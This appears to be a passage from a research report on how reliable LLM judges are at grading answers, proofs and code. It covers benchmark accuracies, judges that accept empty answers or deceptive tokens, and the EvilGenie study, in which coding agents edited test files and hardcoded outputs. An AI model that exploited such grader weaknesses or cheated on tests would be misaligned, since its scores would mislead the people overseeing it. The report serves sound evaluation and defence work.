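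An LLM judge comes with no guarantee, because its instructions make a proper comparison likely but nothing forces the model to carry one out. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution instead of with the answer it was grading. The answer is also part of the judge's input, so its wording or length can affect the verdict in ways unrelated to its correctness. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity* warns, for example, that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers.

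Judges also differ in how developers train them and in what they output:

- A **prompted judge** is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, that gets its instructions only from the template.
- A **fine-tuned generative judge** has had extra training on examples of grading, and writes reasoning or a report along with its verdict. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge are of this kind.
- A **discriminative judge** has had similar training but outputs only a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". The main example is xVerify.

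### Accuracy on ordinary answers

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges grade ordinary model answers. They took questions from 41 sources, collected answers from 22 models, and had at least two people label each candidate answer. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Equal numbers of questions call for numerical answers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and short texts.

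To build VerifyBench-Hard, a harder set, the researchers had five strong judges grade about 1.45 million answers and sampled from those on which the judges split three to two. After people labeled the sample, 1,000 answers remained, of which 291 were right and 709 wrong.

Another team published a different benchmark, also called VerifyBench, in 2026. Gupta and Joshi cite that one for the finding that specialized judges miss valid variants of an answer. VerifierBench, described earlier, tests graders that models write for agent tasks. The accuracies below come from the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, except for the first row, which follows from the proportions of right and wrong answers.

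| Grader (tested in 2025) | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-8B, discriminative | 92.0% | 83.1% |

On the standard set, the judges were much more accurate than Math-Verify, which was right on 86% of numerical answers but only 55% of multiple-choice answers and 52% of text answers, little better than rejecting everything. The judges made most of their mistakes on a few forms of answer. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations. Judges often rejected a right answer because it listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. They also relied heavily on the reference.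 Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

Math-Verify's apparent lead over GPT-4o on the hard set is misleading because most of the answers are wrong, so a grader that rejects nearly everything scores well. The selection also disadvantages the five judges used to find the disagreements, which included Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Zhao and colleagues report results on the same 1,000 answers that allow a fairer comparison. They give each grader's accuracy and its macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. For each grader, only one combination of errors fits both figures. Math-Verify must have accepted about 65 of the 291 right answers (22%) and 14 of the 709 wrong ones (2%), and GPT-4o about 153 right answers (53%) and 19 wrong ones (3%). GPT-4o therefore accepted more than twice as many right answers as Math-Verify, and only about five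 more wrong ones.

GPT-4o's accuracy in their test was 84.3%, nearly 12 percentage points higher than Yan and colleagues found on the same answers. The gap is probably due to different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. A judge's measured error rate therefore applies to its whole setup, including the prompt and model version.

### Answers that a rule matcher has rejected

Some training systems use a judge only to recheck answers that a rule matcher has rejected. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested small judges in this role on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Math-Verify had not accepted. Random guessing had a precision of 17%, so about 17% of these answers were right.

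| Judge (tested in 2025) | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 84% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Prompted | 79% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned generative | 73% | 62% |
| General-Verifier | Fine-tuned generative | 90% | 86% |
| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 90% | 78% |

These precisions are lower than the 99% of rule matchers mainly because so few of the answers were right. If 17% are right, a precision of 84% with a recall of 51% corresponds to a false acceptance rate α of only about 2%. General-Verifier has about the same α and accepts many more of the right answers. The prompted judges missed 40% to 50% of the right answers, partly because the remaining cases were difficult, with many requiring a calculation to show that the two answers were equivalent.

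### Answers with no content

In a failed training run, Zhao and colleagues found that their judge was rewarding outputs such as "Thought process:" with no answer after them. They then tested ten empty answers: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Twelve judges graded each one as an answer to more than 18,000 questions from five sets, with the reference answer in the prompt. The test needs no human labels, because every acceptance is an error.

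The table shows how often each of five prompted judges accepted empty answers, giving the average rate and the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one question set. For comparison, the last column gives the share of ordinary wrong answers each judge accepted on VerifyBench-Hard, calculated from accuracy and macro F1 as before.

| Judge (tested in 2025) | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Ordinary wrong answers accepted |
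|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 3% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 4% |

GPT-4o accepted about 3% of wrong answers on which other judges had disagreed, but about 15% of answers with no content, such as a lone colon. This may be because an ordinary wrong answer visibly conflicts with the reference and a colon does not. The two rates come from different questions, so their exact ratio means little, but a low α on ordinary wrong answers did not keep these judges from accepting answers with no content.

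The averages also hide large differences between question sets and between empty answers. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of MATH questions but to none of the questions in a multi-subject set. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of AIME competition problems but "Solution" for only 0.1%. Someone who tested a judge with one empty answer on one question set could easily miss this weakness.

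Blocking the ten phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of the phrases and tried a few of the results on GPT-4o. The model accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to 50% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

### Bigger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's little more often than chance. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of empty answers and the largest accepted 66.8%.

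The proposed explanation for the rise in error among the largest models is that they tend to solve the question themselves and output YES if their own solution matches the reference, without really considering the answer they were given. Removing the question from the prompt sharply reduced the error on mathematics, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on 471 mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of answers that consisted of an empty symbol, such as a lone bracket, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 8.3%. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and their judges wrote different amounts before giving a verdict. Neither study isolates the cause of the opposite results. Training for mathematics seems to have made the judge worse, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of the same model specialized in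 mathematics, accepted 18.9% of the empty symbols.

### Training judges to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by adding training data. They started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labeled it NO. These sentences typically describe what the problem requires, such as finding two sets and their intersection, without solving it.

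Master-RM-7B is a judge made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 180,000 examples. It accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten test phrases was in its training data. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, so it was not simply rejecting every answer.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from training on ordinary verdicts, before the truncated solutions were added. Qwen2.5-7B with only a prompt accepted 12.6% of empty answers. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1%. The verdicts in those examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted two-thirds of the empty answers, so the smaller model learned to grade from the larger one without picking up this weakness.

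The repair is also narrow. On VerifyBench-Hard, Master-RM-7B accepted about 11% of the ordinary wrong answers, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM-7B only on fixed sets of answers, never as the reward in training. They also describe a study that hardened judges against a known set of deceptive tokens. A new search then found other tokens that those judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

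Fine-tuning can make a judge easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on examples of correct grading, which raised its recall on the rejected answers from 49% to 62%. But it also accepted more answers that began with a misleading opening, such as a claim to know that the answer is correct. Its acceptance rate for these answers rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. General-Verifier, the most accurate judge in the earlier table, accepted 22.1% of them.

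The discriminative judges were much harder to deceive. Across six kinds of deceptive input, including gibberish and instructions addressed to the judge, neither version of xVerify accepted more than 1.1% of any kind. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes reasoning before its verdict gives a deceptive answer more text to influence. They also suggest that training on labels alone may teach a model to ignore features that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

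The results of Zhao and colleagues help separate these two explanations. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, which they call generative, output only YES or NO, as a discriminative judge does, and almost never accepted an empty answer. Omni-Judge, which writes a report, accepted 14.3%. Those results fit either explanation, but the prompted Qwen2.5-72B also output a single word and accepted 66.8%. A short output is therefore not enough to make a judge reject empty answers, and training on labels probably matters more.

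### Judges measured in 2026

The judges described so far date from 2024 and 2025. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) provides a good measurement of a newer one. Its 755 questions are about a type of solar cell, and a program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records, so correctness didn't depend on anyone's judgment. An open model answered each question under six setups, and 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right. The judges saw the reference answer and the permitted tolerance.

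| Judge (tested in 2026) | Wrong answers accepted (α) | Right answers rejected (β) | Reported score (true score 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 very rarely accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. When Han and colleagues had it grade 300 answers again, 99.7% of its verdicts stayed the same. The two small open models, which date from 2025, did far worse. Because most of the answers were wrong, only about 58% of those that Qwen3-8B accepted were right. Having a reference makes a strong judge very accurate on questions like these, but a weak judge still makes many errors.

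Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In their October study, the judges graded 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam and were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the answers, at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. Any mistake that nearly all the judges shared was therefore counted as correct.

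The share of the remaining errors that were false acceptances differed by up to 56 percentage points between models, so two equally accurate judges could bias a benchmark score in opposite directions.

Strong judges can agree almost completely. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (August 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both judged 1,111 answers written by Gemini and disagreed on only one. This suggests that Gemini did not favor its own answers, though both judges would make the same mistake if the reference were wrong. Agreement is lower when the texts are long and loosely worded. In *Peerify* (September 2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether two claims from peer reviews meant the same thing, and agreed with a human annotator on 89.3% of 150 pairs.

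None of these 2026 studies reports how often a judge accepts an empty answer. Their low error rates don't settle the matter, because GPT-4o also rejected nearly all ordinary wrong answers in 2025. There is evidence that open judges are vulnerable to more than the ten phrases. Gupta and Joshi's survey, from October 2026, cites an automated search for deceptive tokens that raised false acceptance above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. They treat this as an upper bound, because more realistic additions to an answer worked at most 58% of the time. It is still unknown whether the leading models of 2026 have this weakness.

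Judges that accept empty answers are a problem for ordinary benchmarks as well as for training, because models sometimes return nothing. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, 500 of the errors that Claude Opus 5.5 made on 1,116 questions were empty refusals. The benchmark counted them as wrong, but a judge that accepted one in ten would have added about 4.5 percentage points to the model's score. Code can reject blank outputs before they reach the judge. For phrases like "Thought process:", a developer can run the ten empty answers through the judge on a sample of the actual questions and count how many it accepts.

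## Judging proofs and reasoning without a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two conclusions match. A proof problem already states the conclusion, so comparing conclusions can't show whether a proof is correct, and two correct proofs may share no steps. Lean can check formal proofs, but most proofs are written in ordinary language, and an LLM judge grading them has to find any errors itself.

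Consider this short proof that x² − x is never negative when x is at least 1:

1. Since x ≥ 1, we also have x² ≥ 1.
2. By assumption, x ≥ 1.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives x² − x ≥ 1 − 1 = 0.

The claim and the first two steps are true, but the third step is invalid because it subtracts one inequality from another, which is allowed only with equations. For example, 5 ≥ 1 and 10 ≥ 1 are both true, yet 5 − 10 is negative. Subtracting in the other order would "prove" that x − x² ≥ 0, which is false for x = 2. The claim can be proved by factoring the expression as x(x − 1), since neither factor is negative. Testing the claim on particular numbers can't expose the mistake, because the claim has no counterexample.

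A judge might repeat the subtraction and miss the error. It might also think of the valid proof itself and accept the flawed one because the claim does follow. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of failure in all the models it studied. In one case the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted an invalid combination of inequalities. In another it invented a missing justification instead of reporting the gap.

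The six models in that study judged, without a reference solution, olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models, but their false acceptance rate was 13 percentage points higher on average.

The smaller models often missed errors that they could find with a different prompt. Naik and colleagues had an AI agent write prompts that each asked for a different kind of check, and tried them on 140 flawed proofs. For 137 of the proofs, at least one of 12 prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the actual error. The model tended to fix proofs, so one prompt told it to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial. However, the agent had tuned the prompts on these same proofs, and some were too strict, rejecting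 up to 37% of correct proofs.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Invalid steps also occur in solutions to questions that have a final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that n² + n is always even. The conclusion is true, but three cases don't prove it. The paper also describes "miracle steps", where the right value appears after steps that don't lead to it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a Llama model that gave the right answer to a competition problem without any intermediate calculation. An answer matcher accepts all of these solutions. This is correct if the task is only to find the answer, but it is a false acceptance if the reasoning must also be valid.

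To measure how common such cases are, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question. Language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and physicists separately did the same for 174 of them. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

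Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Eight of these steps were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that didn't change the answer. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them answered a question about whether adding a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model correctly said "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, when the actual cause is the added mass. The rate of wrong reasoning among right answers is therefore 16% if any false statement counts, but about 1% if only a failed argument does.

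Eight models then judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. Here α is the share of solutions the judge accepted among those with a false step, whether or not the final answer was right. The false rejection rate β is the share it rejected among solutions with a right answer and no false step.

| Judge (tested in 2026) | α | β |
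|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3% | 92% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught almost every error, but only because it rejected almost every solution. Claude Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy, 84%. Comparing final answers with the correct ones would have scored 89%, despite missing all 24 solutions that contain a false step but reach the right answer. When most flawed solutions in a benchmark also have wrong answers, checking only the answers can therefore look like a good way to judge reasoning.

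Giving the judges the correct answer confirms this. On average, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. The share they caught of solutions with a right answer but a false step fell from about 52% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt had warned them that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

Finding the exact mistake was harder still. Without the answer, the judges correctly identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. People find this difficult too. When the physicists and the language models that labeled the data both reported an error, they chose the same step only 51% of the time.

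### What helps a judge grade a proof

Proof problems have no answer key, but a judge can use a worked solution or a marking scheme (a problem-specific rubric that gives points for each part of a proof). Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much each helps. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three models each wrote a proof for every problem, giving 435 proofs.

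Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to draft a marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for one olympiad problem gives one point for reducing it to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. It allows at most 5 of 7 points if the proof of a key lemma is flawed. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes good.

Five experts with competition experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7. They used the scheme as a guide rather than a checklist, so a valid proof by another method could earn full marks. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

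The table shows how far three of the judges were from the experts' scores, on average, with different information in the prompt.

| Information added to the problem and proof | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 points | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, especially for DeepSeek-R1. A solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but the judge still has to work out how much of the theorem an incomplete proof has established. Without either aid, all six judges in the study scored proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average, mainly because they overscored bad proofs. For example, o3 without aids overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points, but it scored good proofs lower than it did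 with both aids.

The best overall setup, ProofGrader, gives o3 both aids, instructs it to credit valid alternative approaches, and takes the median of five runs. Its average error was 0.93 points, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the experts'. It gave too much credit about as often as too little. Some proofs got too many points because they followed the structure of the marking scheme even though a central claim was false. Others got too few because ProofGrader counted the same flaw twice or required justification for trivial steps.

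The error would probably be larger in ordinary use. Ma and colleagues chose the setup by its performance on these proofs, and the setup used the same marking schemes as the experts. When they replaced the schemes with newly generated ones, its agreement with the experts fell.

A score also lets a judge grade a proof without deciding whether it counts as correct, which is left to whoever sets the passing score. In a case that Ma and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, an expert and a judge using a 0–7 scale both gave a proof 6 points. A judge that could only accept or reject the proof rejected it for one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. Ma and colleagues count this against the binary judge because the proof was nearly correct, but by a strict standard of soundness, rejecting a proof with a false inequality is right.

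A judge given a reference solution may not need to be a frontier model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared judges with human graders on 200 olympiad proofs, counting a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the humans 85.1% of the time, averaged over four runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time at about 100 times the cost. When Naik and colleagues tested judges without a reference solution, small models trailed the best frontier model by about 10 percentage points. The two studies differ in other ways, but Grayzel's explanation that a reference solution leaves a weaker judge less to work out for itself is plausible.

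Agreement of this kind still leaves many false acceptances. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most accurate single judge on the full set of 1,000 proofs, accepted 81% of the proofs that humans had passed. But humans had failed nearly one in five of the proofs it accepted, which corresponds to an α of about 10%. Even when Grayzel required three judges to agree, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

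### Leniency in university mathematics

Competition problems come with official solutions and an established way of awarding points. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on more advanced material, using 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs for the problems, and 48 experts graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the passing score. Seven judges then graded the same proofs with a rubric.

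The table gives the published pass rates and error rates for three of the judges. The two β values marked "about" come from solving the reported-score formula at the start of this report.

| Grader | Proofs passed | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

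All three judges were too lenient, and they were much less reliable than their pass rates suggest. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly rejected about 8%, but these errors partly cancelled out, so its pass rate was only 4.5 percentage points too high. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, still accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs.

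The direction of the error also depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were too high by an average of 0.36 and Qwen 2.5 Max's by 0.30. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were too low by 0.14 and Grok 4's by 0.15. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that human experts in complex analysis accept proofs that leave standard steps implicit, while the judges penalize proofs that omit them. They also suggest that the judges reward combinatorics arguments that only look rigorous. Correcting for a judge's average leniency would therefore make its complex analysis scores less accurate.

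In QEDBench, a stricter rubric barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under one that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. This is compatible with the large benefit of marking schemes in ProofBench, because ProofBench compared grading with a scheme to grading without one.

A judge that disagrees with an expert is not always wrong, because experts also disagree with one another. *GTBench* (2026) had experts grade graduate-level proofs in graph theory. Agreement between experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the pair of experts and how the model had been prompted. Agreement between the experts and an LLM judge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The judge seemed to have particular trouble with subtle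 errors in definitions. QEDBench reduced the problem of expert disagreement by assigning two experts to a proof where possible, with a third to settle disputes.

### Why stronger models' errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues found that one judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a strong model's.

A stronger model's errors can be harder for a judge to catch. Suppose a question asks how many real numbers satisfy x² = 2x. A weak model might write that the solutions are 2 and −2. Substituting −2 gives 4 = −4, so a judge can find the error by checking that one line. A stronger model might divide both sides by x, get x = 2, confirm that 4 = 4, and answer that there is one solution. Everything after the division is consistent, but dividing by x assumes that x isn't zero, and zero is also a solution. To catch this error, the judge has to notice a case that the solution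 never mentions. Today's strong models wouldn't miss a case this obvious, but they can miss one in a harder problem.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale. They used another language model to look for superficial errors and found fewer in solutions by stronger models. Harder questions alone don't explain the drop in the catch rate, because the comparison used only problems that every answering model had gotten wrong at least once.

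As problems got harder, judges accepted fewer right answers, but their rate of catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected right answers that disagreed with it. On the hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections.

Some of the other false rejections may have been justified. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so rejecting such a solution for a real flaw in its reasoning counted as a false rejection.

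A more capable judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 65%. The most capable judges in these tests were models like GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, so current judges should do better on the same problems. They may still have the same difficulty with problems they can't solve themselves.

### Judges that solve the problem first

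Judges often solve the problem anyway, so one option is to make solving it a separate step. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the judge first answers the question, and a program then puts that answer into the judge's prompt as the reference.

Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own, which is right for a share s of the questions. If the judge's success doesn't depend on whether the other model succeeded, it rejects a right answer whenever its own is wrong, at a rate of β = 1 − s. A judge that solves 90% of the questions rejects 10% of right answers, and one that solves 40% rejects 60%. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake, which happens at a rate of α = (1 − s)m, where m is the chance that a mistaken judge gives the same wrong answer as the other model.

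Using its own answer as a reference can help a judge accept fewer wrong answers. Lin and colleagues tested 11 judges on answers from three weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, every judge overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Using its own answer as a reference improved a judge's F1 score on this set if the judge's own accuracy exceeded about 50%. The threshold would probably differ for other questions, and Lin and colleagues warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a correct answer.

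The method also makes it easier to choose a judge. With ordinary prompting, whether a judge could solve a question was only weakly related to whether it judged an answer to that question correctly. The relationship was much stronger when the judge used its own answer as the reference. A developer could then pick a judge by testing how well it solves the problems, without labeling its verdicts.

The main danger is that the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading. Yeadon and colleagues created a similar situation by telling judges that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first error without seeing a reference answer. The judges accepted the flawed solution in 98 of these cases (55%) when told that its answer was correct, but in only two when shown the true answer. A judge's own wrong answer may have less influence,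 since nobody has told the judge that it is correct, but a wrong reference can make a judge accept an error it is able to find.

Comparing final answers also doesn't help with right answers reached by wrong reasoning, or with proofs, where the conclusion is given.

### Detecting cheating in code

LLM judges have done much better at detecting cheating in code without a reference answer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by letting them read and edit the test files. Some agents wrote the expected outputs into their programs. A judge saw only the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a shortcut that doesn't work in general, or cheating.

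On the problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 made one known mistake in judging the programs written by two agents, Codex and Claude Code. It flagged a legitimate program as a shortcut because the code contained an adjustable parameter. The paper calls this a false positive, which this report calls a false rejection. GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating on these problems.

There is only limited evidence that GPT-5 misses few cases of cheating. Gabor and colleagues confirmed just 12 cases in the 308 programs, and judging by their published rates, only about four of those were on unambiguous problems. They reviewed the programs that a judge or another automated check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so they could have overlooked cheating that every method missed. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 made two false rejections and missed two cases, though most of these four errors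 were debatable.

Detecting cheating is probably easier than judging a proof because cheating often leaves visible evidence, such as a line that opens the test file or a list of stored outputs. The judge's prompt also described these patterns, and the programs were short. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code is much larger.

More importantly, the judge didn't have to decide whether a program was correct. On unambiguous problems, 21% of Codex's programs and 35% of Claude Code's were honest attempts that failed the tests, and the judge was supposed to call these legitimate. A judge of proofs would have to reject such attempts, which requires finding mistakes that may not be obvious from the text.

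## How the content of the prompt changes a judge's verdict

A judge's prompt can contain a question, an answer to grade, a reference answer, source material, a rubric and instructions for reaching a verdict. Researchers have measured what each part contributes by changing it and keeping the rest of the prompt mostly the same. More information usually makes a judge more accurate, but it can also do harm, because the judge may rely on it instead of examining the answer.

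### The question

Large judges may accept empty answers because they solve the question themselves, which they can't do if they don't see it. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the question from the prompt and repeated their test with ten empty answers. The table shows how often, on average, two sizes of Qwen2.5 accepted them.

| Question set | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
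|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Without the question, the larger model almost stopped accepting empty answers on mathematics, but it still accepted half of them on NaturalReasoning. Solving the question can't explain those acceptances, because the judge couldn't see it. Even on mathematics, the smaller model still accepted the single word "Solution" as an answer to 22% of MATH questions.

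Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics but warn against doing so for general reasoning, where the judge often needs it to determine whether two answers are equivalent. Suppose a question says that a tree was 3 meters tall and asks how its height changed. The reference answer is "It doubled" and the model answers "It reached 6 meters." A judge that sees only those two answers can't determine that the model is right. Some mathematics questions, such as the earlier ones about angles, have the same problem. The experiment used only empty answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers a judge would reject without the question.

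Including the question in the prompt can also make a judge less accurate when it has no reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this on HaluEval QA, which pairs each question with a correct answer and an invented one. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 54% of the correct answers when given the question, but only 20% when given the answer alone. Its balanced accuracy was 14.5 percentage points higher without the question.

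The proposed explanation is that seeing the question leads the judge to generate its own answer and reject answers that differ from it. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. A judge that does better without seeing the question is probably relying on style. Style may distinguish the invented answers in this dataset, but it wouldn't help the judge detect a wrong answer written in the same style as the correct ones.

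### The reference answer

Yan and colleagues measured the value of a reference by having 12 judges grade the VerifyBench answers with and without one. The table gives the accuracy of six of the judges.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
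| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |

Eleven of the 12 judges scored 5.6 to 19 percentage points lower without the reference. The twelfth, a 1-billion-parameter model, scored below chance (50%) with or without it. Among the larger Qwen3 models, having the reference mattered more than size. The 8-billion-parameter judge with a reference beat the 235-billion-parameter judge without one by 14 points.

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges still follow a reference that contradicts what they know. The researchers took questions from four factual datasets and swapped each reference answer for a false one. For example, they changed the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped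 reference, and was supposed to accept whichever matched the reference in its prompt.

The study swapped the reference answer in two main ways. A random swap takes an answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from elsewhere in the dataset. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as one famous goalkeeper in place of another. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions where judges did especially badly. The last column shows how often the judge correctly accepted an answer that matched the swapped reference.

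| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
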